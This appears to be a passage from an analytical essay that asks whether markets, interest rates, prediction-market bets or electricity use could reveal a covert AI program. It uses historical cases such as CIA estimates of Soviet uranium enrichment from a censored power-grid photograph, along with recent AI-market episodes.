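Suppose the observer followed 3,000 shares. A year has about 62 four-day trading periods, which makes 186,000 chances for a share to rise. The companies in the study typically moved about 1.7% a day, or 3.5% over four days. If returns follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce roughly this many rises a year:

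| Four-day rise | Probability in one period | Chance rises per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2.4%, like United Fruit's | 24.5% | 45,500 |
| In the top tenth for that share | 10% | 18,600 |
| At least 7.6%, like Union Minière's | 1.4% | 2,700 |

These counts are rough because real prices make extreme moves more often than a bell curve predicts. Subtracting the whole market's movement would remove some false alarms, but no plausible correction would make the method work. Even if ten secret approvals a year each affected one of these companies, and four of those approvals led to a rise in the top tenth, the observer would have to find those four rises among more than 18,000 others. Looking only for rises large enough to happen once in a thousand periods would still leave 186 false alarms a year, and the average reaction in every country was smaller than such a rise.

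An observer with a shortlist would have done better. Newspaper readers knew that Guatemala had seized United Fruit's land and that Washington was hostile to Arbenz. Between the first secret approval in August 1952 and the coup in June 1954, United Fruit's shares would have had about 11 rises in the top tenth by chance. At most three more could have followed the secret approvals, so if the observer had treated every such rise as an alarm, at best about one in five would have been real. With the same threshold, the observer would have detected none of the three approvals for Anglo-Iranian, because none was followed by a rise in the top tenth.

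Even a real alarm would have suggested only that somebody expected good news for United Fruit, which might have been a coup, a compensation deal or a better banana harvest. An observer who already suspected a plot could have guessed that there was one and what it was for, but would have learned almost nothing about its scale.

An observer looking for a covert AI program would likewise need a reason to watch a particular supplier before its shares moved.

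## What AI share prices, interest rates and betting markets have revealed

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, is the obvious supplier to watch. Its shares react strongly to AI news, and the largest reaction came on January 27, 2025, when traders responded to a Chinese AI model that had been publicly available to download for a week. According to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*, the price fell that day from $142.62 to $118.51, a 17% drop that erased $593.7 billion of the company's market value.

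### A week to react to public news

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024. Its technical report put the computing cost of training at $5.576 million. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason step by step. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and science questions, while OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for an early version of o1 as DeepSeek did for R1. Estimates of the computing cost of other leading models from around that time ranged from $79 million to $192 million.

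Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could train a frontier model so cheaply, the world would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. But when Nvidia's shares fell, the V3 cost figure had been public for 32 days and R1 had been available for four full trading days. Nusca (2025), who writes *Fortune*'s technology newsletter, pointed out the day after the crash that the newsletter had covered DeepSeek the week before. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social media posts, describes the same delay. Machine-learning specialists noticed R1 at once, but public attention peaked only on January 27, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store.

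Some of the delay may have been sensible caution. The cost figures came from DeepSeek itself, and later analyses questioned them. Taboga, relying on market commentary, finds that prices moved only after the first data on the app's popularity and the first outside analyses had circulated. Investors may therefore have already known of DeepSeek's claims and needed the week to check them. They could not check a covert program this way, because no outsider could test the model or count its users.

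Investors also seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion, since demand for AI chips did not decline over the next 18 months. Nvidia's share price reflected news about capability and cost, but it was a poor guide to what that news meant for the company.

Prices reacted faster to the next comparable shock, moving almost immediately after another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Nvidia lost 4.6% in two days, while Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that compete directly with Moonshot, lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba, which also makes leading AI models but has many other businesses, lost only 0.7%. These figures are rough because war news and a wider fall in chip shares also affected the market on those days. But they fit the pattern from the lithium and coup cases, in which news barely moves the share price of a company that has little at stake in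 it.

Both reactions followed a public release. Staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot must have known earlier how good their models were, but Taboga's figures give no sign that this knowledge had reached the market.

### A secret order for 100,000 chips

A covert program would be more likely to affect Nvidia's share price through a large order than through a model release. If it bought 100,000 processors of the kind installed in the first part of Colossus 2, the equipment would cost about $5.6 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks. Even if all of that went to Nvidia, it would be 2.6% of the company's revenue of about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026.

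The effect on the share price would be smaller still. If Nvidia kept half of the $5.6 billion as profit, the order would be worth $2.8 billion to a company valued at about $3.5 trillion just before the DeepSeek crash. By the rule from the lithium case, the shares would rise by 0.08% even if investors went from not suspecting the order to being certain of it. If they expected the same order every year and valued it at 25 times the annual profit, the rise would be 2%, less than half of Nvidia's move in the two days around Kimi K3. The order might also add nothing to Nvidia's sales, because when customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, a secret buyer takes chips that someone else would have bought. Plenty of other news moves the shares, including chip-smuggling scandals.

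Smaller suppliers have more at stake:

- **Power and cooling.** The site would need about 217 MW of IT power. At Epoch's $12 billion per gigawatt, its land, buildings and utility works would cost $2.6 billion. If one manufacturer of cooling or electrical equipment received a tenth of that, the $260 million would be about 2.6% of annual sales for a company with $10 billion in revenue, roughly the size of Vertiv, but 26% for a company with $1 billion.
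- **Memory.** Three very large companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all the specialized memory in AI chips. They sell it mainly to chip companies, so they may not know which data center it ends up in.
- **Networking.** The largest suppliers, including Nvidia itself, are too big for one site to matter much. A small maker of cables or optical parts could be as exposed as Lithium Corp. was.

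A watcher should therefore track the share price of a small cooling or cable company rather than Nvidia's. But such companies also supply ordinary data centers, so a rise in the price might reveal that somebody had placed a large order, but not who or why. If there were one secret site alongside the roughly 350 announced campuses above 100 MW, and each order raised a supplier's shares by the same amount, only one rise in 351 would come from the secret site.

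### Interest rates and expected growth

Interest rates might reveal what investors expect from AI in general. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the reasoning in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save. Either belief should raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In a simple form:

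$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, and ρ is people's general preference for having things sooner. *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The last term, δ, is the yearly probability of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 2, expected growth is 1% and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. Raising expected growth to 2% raises the rate to 5%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add about one percentage point.

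Uncertainty complicates this, because people who are unsure how rich they will be save more as a precaution. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI will soon raise growth permanently to 11%, and a 90% chance that growth will stay at 1%. The average is 2%, but the interest rate does not rise to 5%:

| Expected growth | 1-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for certain | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
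| 2% for certain | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% chance of 1%, 10% chance of 11% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.4% |

A bond is worth most to its owner in futures where money is still scarce. A future in which people are much richer therefore has little effect on the bond's price, and less the longer the bond lasts. In this example, a one-in-ten chance of explosive economic growth raises the 30-year rate by only about a third of a percentage point, so modest long-term interest rates are weak evidence that investors dismiss the possibility.

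In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested whether news about AI moves interest rates. In the latest version, from July 2026, they examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields, the returns that buyers of these bonds receive, fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

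The statistical support is moderate. Andrews and Farboodi compared the changes with those around randomly chosen dates and corrected for testing many kinds of bond. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time, or 8% under a stricter test. With 30 days on either side, the result was no longer significant.

The fall is also the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about AI. With γ equal to 2, a fall of 0.098 points would mean that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year. Alternatively, investors might have decided that extreme outcomes, extinction or limitless plenty, were slightly less likely. Neither change in expectations is an obvious response to a better AI model.

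Several economists have suggested other explanations for the falls in yields. AI may enrich people who already save a lot, who then buy more bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the falls mean that investors expect less growth. In related work, they suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compared open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. If that holds up, whether yields rise or fall depends on who controls the AI as well as on how capable it is.

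The timing of the fall in yields matters more for finding secrets than its direction, because the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some labs let outside experts test a model early, so knowledge of its capability may have spread before the public saw it. But as with the coups, an observer without the list of dates would usually attribute a fall of 0.1 points to an economic report or a central banker's remark.

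Even a perfect measure of investors' beliefs about AI could not locate a covert program. A government bond pays the same whoever builds the AI, so a secret laboratory would affect its price in the same way as a public one if both raised growth expectations equally. A secret laboratory that investors had heard nothing about would not affect the price.

### Bets on particular secrets

Prediction markets are more specific. On Polymarket, one of the largest, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a named event happens by a certain date and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 7 cents implies a probability of about 7%.

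The best-documented leak concerns the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, a soldier named Gannon Ken Van Dyke helped plan the raid. He opened a Polymarket account around December 26, then allegedly placed about 13 bets on American action in Venezuela and Maduro's removal. He staked $33,034 and made a profit of about $409,881.

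These sums roughly show what other bettors believed. If Van Dyke held his contracts until they paid out, the winning ones cost him at most 7.5 cents each on average. Bettors therefore thought the events were unlikely even while someone who knew about the raid was buying, and a person watching only the price would have concluded that an operation was unlikely.

News outlets and social media users reported unusual trading shortly after the raid. On January 6, Van Dyke asked Polymarket to delete the account. Prosecutors announced the charges in April, including fraud and the use of confidential government information for personal gain. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

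*The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026) describes a similar case in Israel. On February 12, 2026, the authorities indicted two people for using classified intelligence to bet during the war with Iran the previous June. One account won all seven of its bets, on questions such as whether Israel would attack on a given day, and made about $150,000.

Other suspicious bets concern AI companies. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 *Wired* report on the dismissal and describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a firm that tracks trading data, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. These were bets on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on Sam Altman's position as chief executive. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 new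 accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. That December, some accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th, and it released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four of these accounts made over $13,000 between them.

The browser bets are the more convincing evidence, because 13 new accounts are unlikely to have appeared at the same time by chance, whereas a $13,000 win on a launch date could easily have come from a good guess. Either way, the bets were about when a product would launch, so an observer could learn very little from them about what it can do.

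Prosecutors have also charged a Google engineer in a case unrelated to AI. On May 27, 2026, they accused Michele Spagnuolo of using confidential search data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). One bet was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of 2025, when market odds implied a "near-zero probability", according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). The FBI later traced the account's cryptocurrency payments. Google said Spagnuolo had found the data with a tool available to all employees (Fortune, 2026).

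In these cases, the behavior of individual accounts was a better signal than the price. A new account that bets heavily on an unlikely event and wins is suspicious. But much of the evidence is the win itself, which comes too late to give a warning. Many new accounts bet on unlikely events, and most lose. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, reports that a watchdog group found 152 accounts that had made about $8 million on war-related contracts. The group found several signs of inside knowledge but no proof. Polymarket, which can see more than outsiders can, had already referred dozens of accounts to prosecutors after its own checks.

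A deeper limitation of prediction markets is that a bet pays only when the outcome becomes public. A soldier who bets on next week's raid can expect to collect soon, but an engineer who bets on a data center that a government plans to hide for ten years can't expect to collect until the secret comes out. Prediction markets are therefore best at exposing secrets that are about to become public, such as a product launch. They might give a few days' warning before a government unveiled a secret AI system, but they offer little reward for exposing one that it meant to keep hidden.

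### What the law now forbids

According to Gizmodo, prediction markets initially indicated that they would welcome bets from people with inside knowledge, which make prices more accurate. Polymarket and its main competitor, Kalshi, now ban trading on stolen or misused confidential information.

American law allows people to bet when they know more than others, unless they use confidential information in breach of a duty to an employer or another source. The Commodity Exchange Act, which prosecutors used against Van Dyke, also bars federal employees from trading on nonpublic government information. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) notes that the Google case was the first against an employee of a public company, and that Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen who lived in Switzerland. American authorities evidently believe they can prosecute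 such bets wherever the bettor lives.

The courts may reject the allegations. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo's lawyers asked a judge in early September 2026 to dismiss the charges. The allegations against Van Dyke were also untested in late August. Tupikova adds that 44 state attorneys general want tighter regulation.

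If enforcement succeeds, fewer insiders will bet, and those who do will have more reason to keep their bets small. These markets already expose few of the secrets that are meant to last, and they will then expose even fewer.

### Results hidden in plain view

A company can hide its results without a secret building. Anthropic is the closest thing to a test case so far, although it openly says it is withholding information. From August to October 2026, it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5.

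Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes an evaluation for which METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

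Outsiders could not check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore learned roughly how fast capability was growing and that important evidence was missing.

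Anthropic had been more reassuring in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version also put the central estimate just below two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was therefore not clearly false, but it left out the most important doubt, that the true figure might already be above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed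 its early warning threshold.

Investors learned much more about Anthropic's finances from its share-sale documents. The company submitted these to the regulator confidentially on June 1, and the full text became public in late October. An amendment in early November listed $895.4 billion in computing commitments and $5 billion spent on short-term computing in the third quarter, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In thezvi's reading of the filing, the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

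On capability, the filing showed investors that Anthropic's management expected a major acceleration, but it gave little of the evidence, so they would have had to trust management's judgment. In a November 10 amendment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

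No published study seems to have tested whether any price moved before METR's report. Anthropic's shares could not have moved on a stock exchange before the report, because they began trading there only on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Futures on the company's value already traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, though Taboga warns that the trading may be too thin to carry much information. A test of those futures would also have to separate the effect of METR's findings from that of the quarterly results, which came out three days before the report.

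The share sale is no clearer. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, well above the price it had planned. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Investors may have been paying for faster AI research, but Anthropic's revenue had also grown enormously.

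The listing lets observers track a share whose value depends almost entirely on one frontier lab, which they could not do when METR published its report. A leaked breakthrough at Anthropic could move that share far more than a secret chip order could move Nvidia's.

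## Estimating Soviet uranium enrichment from electricity supply

Electricity gave Cold War analysts a better measure of a secret program's size than share prices could. In April 1959 the CIA estimated the power supply of a Soviet plant that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Its analysts started from a censored photograph in a popular magazine. Spy-plane photographs later suggested that the estimate was only about 10% too high. Converting the power figure into tons of uranium was much harder.

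Lowenhaupt (1967) described the work in *The Decryption of a Picture*, which appeared in the CIA's in-house journal and stayed secret until 1994. He belonged to the agency's Nuclear Energy Division, which already knew of three atomic sites in the Urals: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk (a closed city now called Novouralsk), and a closed area near Nizhnyaya Tura whose function nobody in Washington knew.

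The CIA did not know how much the sites produced. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a 1954 American estimate that called the lack of evidence on enrichment capacity "one of the most serious gaps" in intelligence on the Soviet program. Analysts could estimate production from electricity use because, as Lowenhaupt put it, a plant's output of bomb material is directly proportional to the electricity it consumes.

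### Reading the control board

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph of the control room of the Urals power grid in Sverdlovsk. It came from the July issue of *Ogonyok*, the Soviet equivalent of *Look* magazine. A large diagram on the wall showed power stations, transmission lines and substations, where lines meet or deliver power to users. A censor had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph cut off part of the diagram.

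Reeves had never seen a Soviet control room. He didn't know whether the board covered the whole Urals or only Sverdlovsk, which way was north, or whether the dots on it were generators, transformers or switches. But a British delegation had visited two power stations in 1957 and counted five generators at one and eight at the other.

He found his starting point in the lower left corner. A Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of the lines leaving the Kama hydroelectric station, and one long panel on the board had the same arrangement. From there he could follow published facts across the picture:

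1. Soviet publications said that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a place called South Substation, which served Sverdlovsk. That identified the large panel where the lines ended.
2. Another 220-kilovolt line reached South Substation from the east. It came from the South Urals power station, by way of Chelyabinsk, which identified the panels along that route.
3. The panel for South Urals had eight generator symbols, and the one for the Mid-Urals station had five. Both matched the British count.
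4. The board therefore covered the whole region, with south on the right, and showed mainly the 110- and 220-kilovolt lines that carry power over long distances.

Reeves needed another five months to work out the details and their implications. He recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, four from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals included a map of the 1945 network. Balloons carrying cameras had photographed the strips of forest cleared for power lines. He also found a copy of the *Ogonyok* picture that showed slightly more of the top of the board, and inferred from it that Novouralsk had a 220-kilovolt substation.

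The technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station to Sverdlovsk, more than 100 miles to the south, but the board showed only one arriving there. The anniversary book gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and found that it ended at Novouralsk. Both lines went to the enrichment plant there, and only one continued to Sverdlovsk.

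### Assigning the power to the atomic sites

The three atomic sites had large substations that weren't needed to supply any city. A photograph from a balloon recovered off Iceland then showed that the 220-kilovolt route bypassed Nizhniy Tagil, the main industrial town on the way. Lowenhaupt concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station, which had nine generators, existed only to supply the enrichment plant and the unidentified complex nearby.

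Reeves estimated the flow from the generating stations and the lines connected to them. He could have used the substations instead if the dots on their panels had been transformers, whose number limits how much power can pass through. He judged that they were switches, which set no such limit. In April 1959 he gave these figures:

- Novouralsk received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, through seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines. That was about half the consumption of Oak Ridge, the American enrichment site.
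- The plutonium reactor at Kyshtym used 150 MW, plus or minus 30%.
- The complex near Nizhnyaya Tura apparently used up to 100 MW.

Other CIA analysts were trying to reach the same answer by estimating all the electricity generated in the region and subtracting what ordinary users consumed. With this method, a small percentage error in either estimate can become a much larger one in the remainder. A 1961 CIA report on reconnaissance photographs put generating capacity in the Urals at about 6,500 MW. Suppose the stations were delivering 5,000 MW, of which the atomic sites took 1,250. If the analysts misjudged the other 3,750 MW by 10%, their figure for the atomic sites would be off by 30%. Reeves avoided most of this error by following power lines to individual sites.

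In July 1959 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Novouralsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. The photographs confirmed that the dots were switches and that the substations looked much as Reeves had deduced. His estimate for Novouralsk was about 10% higher than a later estimate based on the photographs, which was well within his stated range. The photographs showed the actual equipment but could not measure electricity directly, so the later figure was still an estimate. Clouds hid Kyshtym, and Lowenhaupt reports no check of the figure for the reactor.

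The power figure for Nizhnyaya Tura did not show what the site was for. The site turned out to make and store nuclear weapons, and according to Bukharin it had also enriched uranium until the late 1950s.

### From 1,000 megawatts to tons of uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope bomb makers want, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. In the 1950s the main Soviet method of enriching uranium was gaseous diffusion, in which compressors pump uranium hexafluoride gas through a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 are less than 1% lighter than the others and pass through slightly more often. Each barrier enriches the gas only very slightly, so the gas has to go through a very long series of them. A diffusion plant needs so much electricity because its compressors run day and night.

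Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which count how much sorting a plant has done, whatever machines it uses. Three assumptions turn Reeves's figure into a weight of uranium. The plant runs at full power all year, all its electricity goes into enrichment, and each SWU takes 3,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the upper figure that World Nuclear University (2025) gives for gaseous diffusion. Then:

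$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ kW} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}}{3{,}000 \text{ kWh per SWU}} \approx 2.9 \text{ million SWU a year}$$

The number of SWU in a kilogram of product depends on how rich the uranium is when it enters the plant, when it leaves as product and when it leaves as waste:

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_p) + W\,V(x_w) - F\,V(x_f), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

*P*, *W* and *F* are the weights of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) assumes 0.667% uranium-235 in the feed, which had already been through plutonium reactors, and 0.3% in the waste from diffusion plants. Producing one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium then takes 244 kilograms of feed and leaves 243 of waste, and the formula gives about 200 SWU. Fresh natural uranium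 would need about 193 SWU, so the assumption about the feed makes little difference.

Dividing 2.9 million by 200 gives 14.6 metric tons of weapons-grade uranium a year. At the 20 kilograms per warhead that Podvig uses, that would be enough for about 730 warheads.

The real plant produced far less. Podvig estimates from Russian accounts of the plant's history that Novouralsk had a capacity of 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962. In 1959 it could have made between 4.5 and 9 tons a year, so the calculation above is too high by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2. Most of the gap comes from the figure of 3,000 kWh per SWU, and little from the 10% error in Reeves's power figure. If the plant drew about 910 MW, it used between 4,400 and 8,800 kWh per SWU, although some of that electricity may have gone to other things on the site.

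The table shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption. The last row is for centrifuges, more efficient machines that the Soviet Union was already testing.

| Machines assumed | kWh per SWU | Weapons-grade uranium from 1,000 MW, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, at the World Nuclear University figure | 3,000 | 15 |
| Diffusion, if Novouralsk already had its 1962 capacity | 4,400 | 10 |
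| Diffusion, if it still had its 1957 capacity | 8,800 | 5 |
| Centrifuges, at a twentieth of the first row | 150 | 290 |

According to Bukharin, American analysts in 1965 considered their estimates of the power going into Soviet diffusion plants reasonably accurate, but their estimates of the plants' efficiency, and therefore of their output, very uncertain. To improve those estimates, they would have needed to know how the Soviet machines worked, which they could not learn from photographs or power lines.

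Their estimates for the whole country were too high, but still not absurd. NonProArchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarizes an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had made the equivalent of 76 tons of weapons-grade uranium by mid-1961 and would have made about 285 tons by mid-1966. If capacity grew steadily between the dates that Podvig gives for each plant, Soviet plants had done about 13 million SWU of work by mid-1961 and 38 million by mid-1966. That is enough for at most 65 and 190 tons, since some of the work went into fuel for reactors and submarines. The estimate of past production was thus at least 17% too high, and the forecast at least 50%. The estimators must have assumed that the plants used more than 3,000 kWh per SWU, or made other errors that partly canceled out.

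### How centrifuges broke the link

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. It needs far less electricity than gaseous diffusion, which has to force the gas through thousands of barriers. The Soviet Union opened a pilot plant with about 2,400 centrifuges at Novouralsk in 1957, two years before Reeves finished his estimate. The plant's capacity was 1,500 SWU a year, less than 0.2% of the site's total.

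A full-scale centrifuge plant followed at the same site. Bukharin dates its opening to between 1962 and 1964, and Podvig to between 1964 and 1966. By Podvig's estimate, it added about 0.72 million SWU a year, raising the site's capacity by 40%. Diffusion machines with that capacity would have drawn about 250 MW even at 3,000 kWh per SWU, and an analyst with Reeves's margin of error of plus or minus 150 MW might have noticed the extra load.

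Centrifuges needed only a small fraction of that. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) reports that the full change from diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity used for Soviet enrichment tenfold while capacity doubled or tripled. Each SWU therefore took 20 to 30 times less electricity. At that rate, the new plant would have drawn about 8 to 12 MW. The early centrifuges were less efficient than the later ones on which that rate is based, but even if they used three times as much electricity, the plant's load would have been within the margin of error.

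American intelligence missed the Soviet switch from diffusion to centrifuges. In a July 1964 national estimate, analysts judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely because the Soviet Union had such a large diffusion complex. A September 1969 document, summarized in NonProArchive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), still described Soviet centrifuge work as experimental and treated even that as speculative. By 1971 centrifuges provided almost four-fifths of the capacity at Novouralsk.

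The analysts had been warned that centrifuges worked. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had helped develop the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner, briefed American officials in Washington in early 1957, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The Atomic Energy Commission then hired Zippe to reproduce the design in Virginia. In 1960 Union Carbide, one of the commission's contractors, concluded that a small centrifuge plant that could supply a few weapons would need only a few megawatts and would be hard to detect. Zippe's information could have given the CIA reason to stop trusting the old conversion rate, but it didn't show whether Soviet industry had begun mass-producing the machines.

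Estimates based on power use would have become more misleading as the old machines shut down. An analyst who saw electricity consumption fall by nine-tenths and assumed the technology was unchanged would have concluded that Soviet enrichment had almost stopped, when its capacity had at least doubled.

### Megawatts and AI computing

AI computing also turns power into output at a roughly known rate. The rate is easier to find for commercial chips than it was for Soviet diffusion machines, because Nvidia's customers know how fast its chips are and how much power they draw. But the rate keeps improving, from about 780 H100e per megawatt of rated power for servers with H100 chips to about 1,320 for the newer servers in the first part of Colossus 2. An analyst who applied the older rate to the newer site would miss two-fifths of its computing capacity. Developers also keep finding ways to train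 equally capable models with fewer calculations, so the same megawatts would produce a better AI system each year even if the chips never changed.

These gains come in smaller steps than the change to centrifuges. Matching that change would take about six improvements as large as the one from the H100 to the Colossus 2 servers. An analyst who updates the conversion rate with every new generation of chips can keep the error modest if the program uses chips the analyst knows about. If a state designed its own chips, the analyst would face the same problem as the CIA. Epoch AI had a milder version of this problem with the Huawei data center in Wuhu.

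A large load also has more innocent explanations today. In the Urals, 1,000 MW was roughly 15% of the region's generating capacity, and it went to a closed city where the CIA already knew the Soviets were enriching uranium. Even there, Reeves had to account for other heavy users, such as an aluminum plant at Kamensk with its own large power station. An analyst who found an unexplained 1,000 MW load now would have to consider smelters, factories and hundreds of ordinary data centers. Power use can help locate data centers, but the CIA used it to measure a site it had already found by other means. If the CIA had not known about Novouralsk, Reeves would have needed other evidence to show that the electricity was being used to enrich uranium.

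## CIA estimates of Soviet military spending

The CIA used electricity to assess one kind of factory. To assess the whole Soviet military effort, it needed a common unit for missiles, submarines and soldiers, and it used money. The CIA reasoned that better things usually cost more, so a total in dollars or rubles would reflect quality as well as quantity.

The Soviet Union published only one figure for defense spending each year, and in the 1970s and early 1980s it was always between 17 and 18 billion rubles. In 1980 that was 2.8% of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the economy produced. Harrison's *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence* (2003) calls the figure "a transparent lie". Two former Soviet officials later explained that it left out weapons purchases and military research, because the government had moved those costs into the budget for the civilian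 economy.

### Counting weapons and pricing them

The CIA therefore ignored the official figure and built its own from things it could count. Analysts estimated how many weapons, soldiers and military units the Soviet Union had each year, and how much activity such as maintenance they required. They then worked out what each item would cost in dollars in the United States and what it cost the Soviet Union in rubles. If they didn't know the Soviet price, they converted the dollar price using a ratio taken from similar goods. Noren recalls in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that the agency bought Soviet products and asked American manufacturers to value them. Analysts added up these "building blocks" to get the total estimate.

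Here is a small example with invented numbers, for a country whose GNP is 10 billion rubles:

| Item | Quantity | Dollar price | Ruble price | Total, million dollars | Total, million rubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 100 | 10 million | 4 million | 1,000 | 400 |
| Tanks | 1,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Soldiers, for one year | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 150 |
| All | | | | 2,500 | 750 |

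The dollar total measures the size of these forces relative to America's, and the ruble total measures their burden on the country's own economy, which is 7.5% of GNP in this case.

Counting mistakes and pricing mistakes have very different effects. If the analysts overlooked ten missiles, the true ruble total would be only about 5% higher. But if they later learned that missiles and tanks cost twice as many rubles as they had thought, the ruble total would rise from 750 million to 1,350 million and the share of GNP from 7.5% to 13.5%, even though the dollar total and the army itself would be unchanged.

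The choice of currency also affects how much spending appears to grow. If the country drafted another 100,000 soldiers, its estimated military spending would rise by 40% in dollars but only 20% in rubles, because the dollar estimate uses an American wage for each conscript.

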